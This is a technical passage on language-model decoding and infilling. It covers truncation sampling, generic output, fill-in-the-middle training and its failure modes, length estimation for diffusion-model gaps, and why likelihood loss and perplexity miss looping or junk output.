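If bad tokens do lasting damage, the obvious remedy is never to choose one. Top-p, top-k and similar rules remove the least probable tokens, and Hewitt and colleagues explain why those tend to be the bad ones. Likelihood training charges a model −log p for each token in the training text, which becomes infinite as p approaches 0. A model that can't be sure a token is impossible therefore does best to give it a little probability. They treat the model's next-token probabilities as a mixture,

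P(model) = λ × P(true) + (1 − λ) × Q,

where λ is close to 1 and Q is nearly the same for every token. Truncation is then an attempt to remove Q.

With 50,000 tokens and 1 − λ = 2.5%, as in the earlier example, Q adds one in two million to each token's probability. Any token with a noticeably higher probability must get some of it from the true distribution, so a cut-off just above one in two million would remove only tokens that are bad or extremely rare.

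Top-p truncation clearly helped GPT-2. MAUVE scores how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Top-p raised the smallest model's score from 0.589 to 0.874 and the largest model's from 0.882 to 0.944. In *MIXCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 with a loss that more strongly discourages text unlike human writing. The best value of p then moved closer to 1, as one would expect if the new loss left less probability on the unlikely tokens that top-p removes.

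But real errors are less even than Q. After the word "Taylor", the largest GPT-2 gives some implausible tokens more probability than some plausible ones, so no cut-off can separate them. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) therefore assume only that the model never gives a token less than some fraction r of its true probability. The true probabilities of the suitable tokens add up to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least r in total. The unsuitable tokens together get at most 1 − r, so a cut-off at 1 − r removes them all.

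The guarantee requires a high cut-off. If r is 0.95, the cut-off is 5%, which would remove nearly every possible word after "The". A more usual cut-off of 0.1% is guaranteed to work only if the model never underestimates a token's probability by more than 0.1% of its true value, which is unrealistic. The theorem shows why a cut-off can work, but common settings also depend on the errors being spread over many tokens.

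Finlayson and colleagues attribute some of the uneven errors to the softmax bottleneck. GPT-2 computes about 50,000 token scores from around a thousand numbers, so it can't set each token's probability independently. Their smallest example has three tokens whose scores are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29 times a single number. When that number is 2.55, the probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17.

If training has minimised the loss, the sum 0.55p₁ + 0.71p₂ + 0.29p₃ must be the same for the true probabilities as for the model's. The example also assumes that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's. True probabilities of 0, 0.70 and 0.30 meet both conditions, so the first token could be entirely wrong even though the model gives it a probability of 0.33. The third token must be suitable, because no set of probabilities that meets both conditions gives it zero. But the model gives it only 0.17,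 so a probability cut-off would remove it before the first token.

They turned this reasoning into a sampling rule for GPT-2. At settings close to greedy decoding, the rule raised MAUVE by 0.018 to 0.028 compared with an ordinary cut-off, and using more of the model's score matrix in the test raised MAUVE further. At looser settings, neither the rule nor the cut-off was consistently better. The bottleneck therefore seems to cause some of GPT-2's errors, but correcting for it adds little to what an ordinary cut-off achieves.

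### How too much truncation makes text generic

Truncation also removes good tokens. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 always picks "Trump". Hewitt and colleagues found this strictness useful when the prompt asked for a country's capital, because top-p allowed only the correct answer. In open-ended writing, it removes the tokens that would end a repetition loop and much of what makes a text specific.

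Specific words are vulnerable because they have so many alternatives. In an invented example, ten generic words, such as "important" and "many", each have a probability of 6% at one position, while 2,000 names, places and technical terms share the remaining 40%, at 0.02% each. The last column of the table assumes a passage with five such positions.

| Decoding rule | Generic word at one position | Generic words at all five |
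|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 60% | 8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 67% | 13% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 95% | 75% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 99% | 95% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% |

With top-k, the passage usually contains nothing specific, even though the model gave specific words 40% of the probability at every position. Each generic word also makes the context less informative, so the model may give generic words even more probability at the next position. The result is fluent and hard to fault, but it could follow almost any prefix.

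GPT-2 Large's output follows this pattern. Holtzman and colleagues used a score called Self-BLEU to measure how much the texts in a collection overlap. Human texts scored 0.31 and top-p texts with p = 0.95 scored 0.32. Top-k with k = 40 scored 0.39, and adding a temperature of 0.7 raised this to 0.44. Increasing k to 640 lowered the score to 0.32, but a large k also lets in more bad tokens. In the whale example, a top-k continuation went straight to an unrelated notice about the closure of a pumping station.

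Holtzman and colleagues suggest that making every word as predictable as possible leads to bland text because people try not to state the obvious. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation include being informative. They think larger models trained in the same word-by-word way are unlikely to solve the problem. If they are right, the less probable words that severe truncation removes may include the ones that would have given a person a reason to write the sentence.

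### What models write when the prefix says little

Drift cannot be defined for a prefix with almost no content, but such a prefix shows what a model writes when it has to supply the subject itself. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used 36 such prompts, including "Actually," and "Let's break this down." as well as single punctuation marks. They drew 16,000 samples of up to 4,096 tokens from each of 16 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They left out the chat template, the fixed text that normally marks the user's and the model's turns.

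Most of the output had a recognisable subject. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%, while Llama models most often wrote literary text. Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. A model given an uninformative prefix can therefore still write about a recognisable subject, probably one that was common in its training.

Kwon and Zou found degenerate text in 6.8% of samples, with rates ranging from 1.9% for the DeepSeek models to 10.3% for the Qwen models. They counted only loops, in which a string of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the output. A page of varied platitudes would therefore count as normal text.

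Their subject labels don't measure emptiness either, because the language model that assigned them would still label a vague article on education "education". The researchers cut each looping sample at the start of its loop before labelling it, and they excluded the 3.8% of samples for which the labelling failed or returned "unknown". Some of these may have been empty, and others may have looped so early that little text remained to label, in which case the true rate of loops would be slightly higher.

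The loops suggest that models sometimes produce empty text before they start repeating themselves. Polite phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's looping samples and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's. One sample contains the phrase "a good stopping point", followed by a goodbye and then more thanks to the reader. The model seems to have reached the end of its content without producing the end marker. Qwen's loops began after 6,314 characters on average, which means that many of these samples contained several pages of ordinary text before the loop.

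With the chat template restored, the models often responded sensibly to the same prompts with a short question, such as what the user would like to think through. But the template also made some creative answers more alike. When Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers with the template described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Temperature and top-p were the same in both cases, so truncation can't explain the difference. This result from a single prompt suggests that the habits models learn for chat can make their writing generic even when the decoding rule leaves plenty of alternatives.

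## How a fill fails to join the text around the gap

A fill has to end where the suffix can follow it, while a continuation can end after almost any sentence. Bavarian and colleagues argue that this makes infilling harder than continuation, because the model has to continue from the prefix, lead into the suffix and stop at the right point. Their measurements partly support this claim. Their models had a higher perplexity on whole documents rearranged for infilling than on the same documents in their normal order, but they predicted the missing middle of a document better with the suffix than without it.

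### Moving the middle to the end

A left-to-right model can't use the text that follows a gap when filling it, so Bavarian and colleagues moved the middle of training documents to the end. They split a document at two random points, then put a boundary token before each piece and an end marker after the last one. The model trains on the rearranged document with the usual next-token loss. By the time it reaches the middle, both the prefix and the suffix are in its context.

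To fill a gap, the program supplies everything except the middle, and the model generates tokens until it produces the end marker. The pieces can come in two orders, which the table shows for the sentence "She ate leftover pasta for lunch" with "leftover pasta" missing.

| Order | Given to the model | Generated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-suffix-middle | prefix token, "She ate", suffix token, "for lunch", middle token | "leftover pasta", end marker |
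| Suffix-prefix-middle | prefix token, suffix token, "for lunch", middle token, "She ate" | "leftover pasta", end marker |

The boundary tokens in the second row are deliberately placed to match what the first order would produce for a document with an empty prefix and the middle "She ate leftover pasta". Training on the first order therefore includes some practice in the second. A model with 844 million parameters that had trained only on the first order passed 62.5% of tests with one missing line of code when the pieces came in the second order. When trained only on the second order, it passed 58.6% in that order but only 2.3% in the first. Training on an equal mixture of the two gave about 62% in both.

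Rearranging up to 90% of the training documents to teach infilling did not measurably harm ordinary left-to-right prediction. Teaching it later took much more training. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens in normal order needed another 50 billion, with 90% of documents rearranged, to match one trained on infilling from the start. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Completion to Editing*, describe training on rearranged documents as the industry standard for code completion.

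### Four kinds of bad fill

Some gaps are hard for anyone to fill. When the suffix is unrelated to the prefix, models tend to write very long fills and reach the length limit before they connect to the suffix. In one of Bavarian and colleagues' examples, the fill has to lead from a dentist telling the narrator that all their teeth must come out to the defeats of the Ottomans in the First World War and the French at Waterloo. In the sample, the dentist says "No, I'm afraid not", and the text jumps to "No one can predict the future" and then to the Ottomans.

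A fill can also fail to lead into the text after the gap even when the connection is easy to make. Another text begins with a narrator who only liked playing video games as a child and ends with how they became interested in AI research. One fill connected the two through an interest in programming bots to play the games. A second described 13-hour days of play until it reached its token limit, so the joined text reads "I would often skip classes and go to and that's how". Cutting this fill back to its last complete sentence, as a program can do with an unfinished continuation, would make it grammatical but still wouldn't explain the interest in AI.

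In other cases, the model writes its own ending to the prefix and ignores the suffix. For example, the fill might bring a lost expedition safely home when the suffix begins with the crew still on the ice. The prefix and fill are coherent together, as is the suffix on its own, so the contradiction appears only where the fill meets the suffix.

The last failure is a loop. If the model copies the suffix into the fill instead of producing the end marker, it can go on copying indefinitely. In an example from Bavarian and colleagues, the model repeats "The way is not in the sky. The way is in the heart." until it reaches the token limit in the middle of a sentence. The program then attaches the real suffix, and the text ends "The way is in the the heart." Even large models did this. Infilling may be especially prone to such loops because the suffix is already in the context, so even the first copy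 is a repetition, and self-reinforcement makes it more likely.

### Why the end marker comes too late

The end marker often has a low probability even where stopping would be right, because most gaps can be filled well at many different lengths. Suppose writers would fill a certain gap with one, two, three, four or five sentences, each equally often. A fifth of them stop after the first sentence, so a perfect model gives the end marker a probability of 1/5 there. The probability rises to 1/4 after the second sentence, 1/3 after the third, 1/2 after the fourth and 1 after the fifth.

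Sampling from this perfect model would produce fills of suitable lengths. A real model may assign the end marker a probability well below 1 even at the last suitable stopping point, so the fill can run past every place where it could have joined the suffix. If the end marker has a probability of 0.3 at each suitable stopping point, a fill misses three in a row 34% of the time (0.7³). The table gives the chance of missing every suitable stopping point.

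| Probability of the end marker at each point | One stopping point | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |

A fill is most likely to fail when the gap has only one point where it can stop. In "She ate … for lunch", a fill that continues past "leftover pasta" will probably include "for lunch", repeating the words after the gap. The training data has no examples of recovering from this, because the middle of a real document always leads straight into its suffix.

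The decoding rule can make the problem worse. Bavarian and colleagues show a list that runs from "Dogs are friendly animals" to "Crocodiles are ferocious animals". Every line is acceptable, and none is obviously the last. If the end marker has a probability of 0.3 after each line and the line break that starts a new item has 0.6, greedy decoding chooses the line break every time. Top-p sampling can remove the end marker when other tokens already add up to p.

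Ding, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Horizon-Length Prediction*, measured how much late stopping lowers the pass rates of code models. Many tests of code infilling hide this effect because they cut off surplus text by a rule, such as keeping only as many lines as the original had. A program editor can't apply such a rule, since nobody knows the right number of lines in advance. Without such rules, the pass rates of four models fell by 1.8 to 5.2 percentage points. In one example, the model filled the gap correctly but went on to write the last lines of the program, which the suffix already contained.

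Cutting a fill short can't repair every bad join. In another of their examples, a Python class has to set up a voice and then a speech recogniser, and the suffix begins with "Recognizer()". The fill therefore has to set up the voice first and end halfway through a line, with "speech." The model wrote both commands but set up the recogniser first, so "Recognizer()" ended up attached to a finished line. Cutting the fill after "speech." would have joined the suffix correctly but deleted the command that set up the voice.

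### Signals of how much is left

An easy remedy is to put the gap in a numbered list, after complete numbered examples. The numbers mark where the fill belongs and where the next item starts. Bavarian and colleagues found that this helped considerably, although the model sometimes started a new list, and they give examples instead of success rates. Examples without numbers often made the fills worse, because it was unclear whether the model should join the suffix or treat it as another example. They also recommend generating several fills and preferring those that end with the end marker.

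Ding and colleagues changed the training instead. Ordinary training provides only one end marker per fill, so most tokens in the fill carry no explicit information about when to stop. Their method, horizon-length prediction, makes the model estimate at every token how much of the fill remains. In a fill of M tokens, the correct answer after token t is (M − t)/M, so after the second of five tokens it is 0.6. A small extra layer computes the estimate from the network's internal state hₜ, and the training loss becomes

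L = L(next token) + 0.1 × Σₜ |σ(w · hₜ) − (M − t)/M|,

where w holds the layer's weights and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Developers discard the layer after training, so it adds no cost when the model is in use. The model still stops by producing the end marker.

Each of the four models received the same further training with and without the extra loss. The table shows the percentage of completed programs that passed their tests. The last column gives the results for models that had ordinary training but used a rule to cut off surplus text.

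| Model | Ordinary training | With length prediction | Ordinary training and cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 47.7 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 61.4 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 53.4 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 56.5 | 57.9 | 59.7 |

Length prediction, which uses no knowledge of the test, achieved 28% to 54% of the cutting rule's gain. The improvement was sometimes larger on tasks drawn from whole software projects. In one set of cases, StarCoder2 7B reproduced the missing code exactly 23.3% of the time, up from 18.8%. Training the smallest model to predict the next four tokens at once, another way to make it account for later text, lowered its pass rate to 46.7%.

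Ding and colleagues also used a linear formula to estimate the remaining length from the models' internal states. On new text, the formula explained 36% to 52% of the variation for models with ordinary training, and 91% to 93% for models also trained to predict the remaining length. Their conclusion that ordinary training gives a model no awareness of the remaining length is too strong, since 36% to 52% is well above zero. The higher figures are unsurprising, because those models were trained to predict the quantity being measured. The pass rates are better evidence that the method helps.

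### Writing from both ends

*Meet in the Middle* (Nguyen, Karampatziakis and Chen, 2023) takes a different approach, training one network to predict text in both directions. To fill a gap, the network writes forwards from the prefix and backwards from the suffix at the same time, until the two passages meet.

Suppose the prefix is "The quick" and the suffix is "dog". The forward half might read "brown fox jumps over", and the backward half, in normal order, "over the lazy". Both contain "over", so the program can join them there. The fill then leads into the suffix without needing an end marker.

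Common words can cause false matches. Two halves that both contain "the" may have nothing else in common, and joining them at that word could produce nonsense. Nguyen and colleagues therefore required four matching tokens in a row. They also gave the backward half to the forward model to check whether that model would have generated the same tokens. If only some of the tokens pass this check, the program keeps those and continues generating from the first mismatch. If the two halves never match, the program returns whichever complete sequence has the higher probability, with no guarantee of a good join.

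With 2.7 billion parameters, the two-ended method passed 26.3% of infilling tests, compared with 22.8% for a fill-in-the-middle model of the same size. This version had an extra attention mechanism that let each half use the other as it was being written. Without the mechanism, the method passed 24.7%, and at 1.3 billion parameters it had no advantage, passing 15.6% compared with 15.7% for the fill-in-the-middle model. That makes sense, because nothing guides the forward half towards the suffix if it can't use the suffix. The two-ended method was also 3% to 6% faster at 1.3 billion parameters, which is a small gain for a more complicated system.

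### Gaps that begin or end inside a word

The text before a gap can end partway through a word, as when a programmer asks for a completion after typing "from sym" or a writer deletes half a word along with the sentence after it. In normal text, "sympy", the name of a Python library, may not start with the same token as the fragment "sym", so the fragment can be an unusual context for the model even though its characters are ordinary.

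Bavarian and colleagues compared three ways of choosing where to cut the training documents, using a model with 411 million parameters.

| Cuts in training | Pass rate, one missing line | Pass rate, gap between two random characters |
|---|---|---|
| Between lines | 58.6% | 1.5% |
| Between tokens | 54.8% | 10.2% |
| Between any two characters | 55.7% | 32.1% |

Models that weren't trained on words split by the gap almost always failed on them, while training on such words only slightly reduced performance on other tasks. *Are you going to finish that?*, a 2026 study of the partial token problem, found that the problem also damages continuations and is common in ordinary use of languages where spaces don't reliably separate units of meaning.

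In *Empowering Character-level Text Infilling by Eliminating Sub-Tokens*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2024) describe a drawback of training on fragments, which is that the same context can have different correct next tokens, so the model has to divide its probability among them. In their example, "A fine day", the token after "A" is " f" if the cut comes after "A f", but " fi" if it comes one letter later. Most of the probability should still go to whole words, since a rearranged document contains at most four fragments. But the fragments sit at the edges of the gap, where one wrong token can stop a program from running.

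Their remedy is to have the model write only whole lines. The program gives it the incomplete lines before and after the gap as separate pieces. Given "A f" and "day.", the model has to write "A fine day." The program then checks that the output starts and ends with the given fragments and removes them.

With this format, Code Llama 13B's pass rate on tests with gaps between random characters rose from 63.6% to 72.4%, and StarCoder-15B's rose from 66.4% to 67.7%. Part of the gain may come from the extra 20 billion tokens the models trained on to learn the format. The output still failed the check for fit in 18.7% of cases for a model with one billion parameters and 9.4% for one with 15 billion.

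The order of the pieces matters here too. Before the change, Code Llama 13B did better on single missing lines in the suffix-prefix-middle order (85.6%, against 75.9% in the other order) but much worse on random gaps (41.9% against 63.6%). The suffix-prefix-middle order has no boundary token between the prefix and the fill, so nothing indicates that "f" and "ine" are two parts of a word.

Zhang and colleagues go further and let the model rewrite the text around the gap. They wanted to use chat models, whose fixed conversation format conflicts with the boundary tokens. A user has to describe the gap in words instead, and the model then fills it much less accurately. In one test on software projects, DeepSeek-V3's base model reproduced 61.9% of the missing code exactly, while the chat version reproduced 39.0%. The chat version reached 56.1% when it first copied the lines around the gap and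 then wrote a replacement for them.

Rewriting also helps when the given text contains a mistake. Zhang and colleagues put errors into the five lines around each gap and asked for code that was correct as a whole. Two base models using the fill-in-the-middle format scored 0%, while the DeepSeek chat model scored 24.5% using search and replace. The comparison is lopsided because a model that can only insert text cannot correct the text around the gap, but it illustrates that some gaps have no good fill until someone changes the prefix or suffix.

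### Gaps of a fixed length

Diffusion language models can use the text on both sides of a gap without rearranging it, because the program puts a row of masks between the prefix and the suffix. But each mask normally becomes exactly one token, so someone has to choose the length of the fill before the model writes any of it.

In a chat, a diffusion model can end a short answer by filling the spare positions with end markers. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (Liu, Yang and Su, 2026) points out that the model's usual training doesn't teach it to do the same inside a gap. In the paper's example, the correct line of code has ten tokens. When given four masks, the model wrote a line that broke off early. When given sixteen, it wrote extra code, including a possible division by zero, because it had to fill the remaining positions.

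Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't Iterate*, show that LLaDA fits its text closely to the available space. They asked it for the total of 13 books and 23 books. The answer, 36, takes two tokens, and LLaDA answered correctly when given two masks. They then gave it one mask but numbered the positions as if there were two, leaving one position empty. LLaDA wrote "3" when the empty position came after the mask and "6" when it came before. Apparently the model had computed the whole answer but written only the digit that belonged in the masked position.

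Gap length has a large effect on pass rates. Given the true length, LLaDA filled in a missing line of Python correctly in 87.6% of cases. With a gap of fixed length, its best result was 55.8%, at 16 masks, and with four masks it scored 22.4%. Some tests avoid the problem. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026), for example, always gave the model 64 positions and kept only the first line of its output. That works when the answer is known to be a single line, but not in ordinary use.

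A fill of the right length can still fail to join the text around it. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) compared masks placed in the gap with masks placed after a chat request that quoted the prefix and suffix. The number of masks was correct in both cases, but the model did much better with the masks in the gap. When the masks followed the chat request, 175 of 1,033 fills failed their tests even though they differed from the original only in spaces and line breaks. Of these, 156 lacked the final line break, so the first line of the suffix often ended up attached to the end of the fill.

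### Estimating the length

Liu and colleagues found that a model's first predictions for a gap give a clue to the right length. With L masks in the gap, the model initially gives each possible token a probability at every position. They took the highest probability at each position and averaged these over the gap to get a measure they call confidence. As L varies, confidence tends to have a local peak near the true length.

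A second pattern obscures the peak. Confidence is higher in short gaps whatever the content, because most of their positions are close to the given text, which narrows the options. Choosing the length with the highest confidence would therefore favour fills that break off early. Liu and colleagues measured this length bias on 100 problems, leaving out lengths within four tokens of the correct one, and fitted the curve

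B(L) = 1.00 × e^(−1.77L) + 0.56 × e^(−0.06L) + 0.24.

Dividing the confidence by B(L), the expected confidence for L masks, corrects the bias. Suppose confidence is 0.65 with four masks and 0.60 with ten (invented figures), so four scores higher before correction. If B(L) is 0.68 for four masks and 0.55 for ten, the corrected values are about 0.96 and 1.09, and ten scores higher.

CAL starts from an initial length and tries longer and shorter gaps one token at a time. For code, the search stops in each direction after four steps without improvement. CAL needs no extra training, and a curve fitted on one LLaDA model also worked for other models and for prose. The correction helped greatly when the search started from a short gap. Starting from four masks, LLaDA passed 70.4% of tests with it and 35.8% without it.

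CAL's accuracy still depends on its starting point. Xu and colleagues found that its estimates were off by an average of 3.6 tokens when it started from four masks and 24 when it started from 32. Most answers in the test were short, and a search that starts far from the peak usually stops before reaching it.

CAL also helped less with prose, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the number of valid fills. On short stories with two to eight missing tokens, the average score for word overlap with the original rose from 15.0 to 19.5 out of 100. When fills of several lengths would suit a gap, there is no sharp peak, for much the same reason that the end marker has a low probability at any one point. Good fills that use different words from the original also score lower on this measure.

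Xu and colleagues avoid the search with PILL, which puts a single mask in the gap, runs the model once and passes the model's internal states at the mask and neighbouring tokens to a small network trained to predict the fill's length. The estimates were off by 2.5 tokens on average. Since an error of even two tokens can ruin a line of code, PILL writes five fills in parallel, with lengths up to two tokens either side of the estimate, and chooses one by a probability score.

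On the single-line test, LLaDA passed 71.4% with PILL, compared with an average of 64.7% with CAL over four starting lengths. PILL took 7% longer than filling a gap of fixed length, while CAL took 94% longer. Using only PILL's estimated length, without trying the other four, gave 66.0%. Always choosing the best of the five fills would have given 81.9%, so many of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong fill. With the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA, CAL did slightly better than PILL, passing 69.8% against 67.9%.

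Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DreamOn*, instead trained diffusion models to change the length of the fill as they write, using two special tokens. When the model predicts an expansion token, the program replaces it with two masks, and when the model predicts a deletion token, the program removes it. To create training examples, the researchers merged some neighbouring tokens into an expansion token and added up to 64 deletion tokens at the end of the missing part.

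The table compares fixed-length gaps with CAL and DreamOn on filling in single missing lines, for different starting numbers of masks. Dream-Coder, a diffusion model for code, had a 93.3% pass rate when given the true length.

| Model and method | 4 masks | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, fixed gap | 22.7% | 51.0% | 56.6% | 49.0% |
| LLaDA with CAL | 70.4% | 73.6% | 65.2% | 52.6% |
| Dream-Coder, fixed gap | 24.9% | 61.2% | 72.6% | 62.4% |
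| Dream-Coder with DreamOn | 88.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 91.6% |

Both special tokens were necessary. Without expansion, the pass rate from four masks fell to 25.1%, and without deletion, the rate from 64 masks fell to 37.8%. Gaps of several lines remained harder and more sensitive to the starting length, with pass rates of 50.2% from four masks and 63.8% from 64. The 64-mask result still exceeded the 58.7% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a left-to-right model trained for infilling. Unlike CAL and PILL, DreamOn requires fine-tuning. Its training examples were Python programs like those in the test, so it is less clear how well it would work on prose.

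Even in a gap of the right length, neighbouring tokens can clash. A diffusion model that fills several positions in one step chooses each token independently. Suppose "leftover pasta" and "a sandwich" are equally likely fills for "She ate … for lunch", and each word is one token. If the model fills both positions at once, half of its fills will be "leftover sandwich" or "a pasta". Filling one position at a time avoids this but is slower. *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* describes a compromise in which a small left-to-right model chooses the tokens within each short block, guided by the diffusion model's probabilities. On code, this kept the original accuracy at about twice the speed. Tokens in different blocks can still clash if the model writes them in the same step.

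## What likelihood training leaves unpunished

Models that loop, drift or write past the end of a gap can still predict human text well. The training loss measures only the probability a model gives to text that people wrote. Giving probability to text that only a model would write raises the loss indirectly, by leaving less for human text, and the increase can be tiny.

### Two directions of divergence

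Let P(x) be the probability that a person writes text x, and Q(x) the model's probability for it. The average loss on human text is −Σ P(x) log Q(x), which splits into two parts:

−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first part of the loss is the entropy of human text, which no model can change. Training can therefore lower the loss only by lowering the second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data to the model. This divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

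The divergence weights each text by how often people write it. If the model gives almost no probability to something people do write, the logarithm becomes very large. Text that nobody writes has P(x) = 0, so its own term is zero however often the model produces it. It raises the divergence only because probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves less probability for human text. A model that writes junk a fraction ε of the time, and otherwise matches people perfectly, gives every human text a probability of (1 − ε)P(x), so its divergence is −ln(1 − ε) nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it writes junk 1% of the time, the divergence is about 0.01 nats per text.

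The reverse divergence, Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)), weights each text by how often the model writes it. The table compares the forward and reverse divergences for two invented models.

| Model | Data to model | Model to data |
|---|---|---|
| Writes half of all good texts a million times too rarely, and the rest twice as often as people do | 6.6 nats | 0.7 nats |
| Writes every kind of good text, but junk half the time | 0.7 nats | Infinite |

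Likelihood training would strongly prefer the second model, while a reader who sees only samples would prefer the first.

The direction of the divergence matters only when a model matches human text imperfectly, because an exact match would minimise both divergences. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to data with several clusters. Minimising the divergence from data to model gives a wide curve that covers every cluster but also the empty space between them. Two other measures of fit give a narrow curve that covers one cluster well and ignores the rest.

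### A model that writes junk 99% of the time

Theis and colleagues also describe an extreme case, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good model p and a junk model q, and build a mixture that uses q for 99% of its samples:

Q(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x) ≥ 0.01 p(x).

Taking negative logarithms gives

−ln Q(x) ≤ −ln p(x) + ln 100.

The mixture's loss on any text is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher than the good model's. This limit doesn't grow with the length of the text. Over 1,000 tokens, the increase is at most 0.0046 nats per token, enough to raise a perplexity of 20 to 20.09. Few readers of a results table would notice that difference, even though almost everything the mixture writes is junk.

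Conversely, if q reproduces memorised training examples instead of junk, 99% of the samples look perfect, and the loss still rises by at most 4.6 nats. A model that only reproduces its training examples produces excellent samples but has a terrible loss on new data. Theis and colleagues, writing mainly about images, conclude that loss and sample quality are largely independent.

They add that the mixture may still work well in applications that start from real data. For language, a short human-written prefix is enough to shift the odds heavily towards the good model. Suppose the good model has a perplexity of 20 and the junk model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. A human-written token is then, on average, about 2,500 times more probable under the good model. After one token, the odds are 25 to 1 in favour of the good model, and after two they are about 63,000 to 1.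 The mixture would therefore usually write junk without a prefix, but continue a human-written one sensibly.

This protection fails if the junk begins after the prefix. A model could continue any prefix well 1% of the time and badly the other 99%, and the same bound would apply to the continuation. On human text, most of the 4.6 nats would fall on the first token or two after the prefix, and they would barely raise the average loss over 1,000 tokens.

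The bound shows that such a model can have a low loss, but not that real training produces one. Loops are the closest real example. Human text so rarely repeats a sentence immediately that a model's predictions after two copies barely affect its loss, whether they end the loop or continue it.

### Equal loss, different output

Experiments on infilling show that models with nearly the same loss can differ in practice. Bavarian and colleagues trained two models with 6.9 billion parameters on code, rearranging 50% of the documents for one and 90% for the other. They then ran the completed programs against tests.

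| Missing part | Pass rate, 50% rearranged | Pass rate, 90% rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 73.0% | 75.1% |
| Several lines | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| Between two random characters | 52.1% | 55.1% |

In a separate series of shorter training runs at several model sizes, raising the share this way barely changed infilling loss. Bavarian and colleagues had originally chosen 50% because early experiments that measured only loss suggested that 90% would bring almost no benefit. By the time they saw the benefit in the pass rates, retraining the whole series would have cost too much.

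They found a similar mismatch when they compared rearranging documents before and after cutting them to fit the model's context. If the rearranging comes first, the cut can remove the entire prefix or suffix from an example. Cutting first avoids this and gave consistently higher pass rates, but it improved the loss by only about 0.001 nats per token.

One possible reason is that whether a fill works depends on a few tokens. Suppose better training raises the probability of the end marker at the only suitable stopping point from 0.3 to 0.6. Far fewer fills then run past that point, but the loss falls by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is about 0.0007 nats per token in a 1,000-token document.

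Pruning can also increase repetition while leaving perplexity largely unchanged, according to *FOCUS & RePAIR*. After pruning and fine-tuning, a Llama model's rate of repetitive output rose from 5.9% to between 12% and 15% under top-p sampling, and from 26.6% to more than 63% under greedy decoding. Developers who checked only perplexity and standard task scores could miss the increase.

### Low perplexity on a wrong answer

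Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that for one task, a large class of models must have such a blind spot. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The model is a Transformer that reads from left to right, and its method of encoding token positions meets a technical condition that most common methods satisfy.
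- It uses greedy decoding.
- For some endless string, it copies every opening stretch correctly and gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half.
- No probability it computes falls below some fixed minimum.
- The string to be copied is long enough.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues. If two long inputs of equal length end in the same token and differ in a small enough fraction of their tokens, these models give almost the same output probabilities for both.

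Flipping one bit of a long string that the model copies correctly barely changes the model's probabilities, because that bit is a tiny fraction of the input. Greedy decoding therefore still produces the original string, which is now wrong in one place. The correct answer still has a low perplexity, because the model gives high probabilities to all its other bits. The flipped bit's probability can't fall below a minimum, which limits its penalty, and averaging over the whole string makes that penalty negligible.

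For example, suppose the string has 10,000 bits and the model gives every correct bit a probability of 0.999, except the flipped one, which gets 0.001. The flipped bit accounts for 6.9 of the roughly 17 nats of total loss, and the perplexity is 1.0017, compared with 1.0010 for the string that the model copies correctly. If the model were completely certain about the original string, the perplexity of the correct answer to the altered one would approach 1, the lowest possible value, as the strings got longer.

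Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction with strings of 0s, some ending in a 1, on a small Transformer they had trained to copy and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the perplexities for the two kinds of string converged. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes tended to end its answer early.

The theorem is about a wrong bit in a copying task, which is very different from a page of empty prose. The length at which the failure must appear depends on how sensitive the network is to its input, so it could be impractically long for some models. But the failure is unavoidable in any model that meets the theorem's assumptions, whereas the 99% mixture has to be built on purpose.

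Averaging is only part of the problem, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each with constant confidence. One is right 70% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.61. The other is right 80% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 0.99, for an average loss of 0.93. Choosing by perplexity would select the first model, even though it is less accurate.

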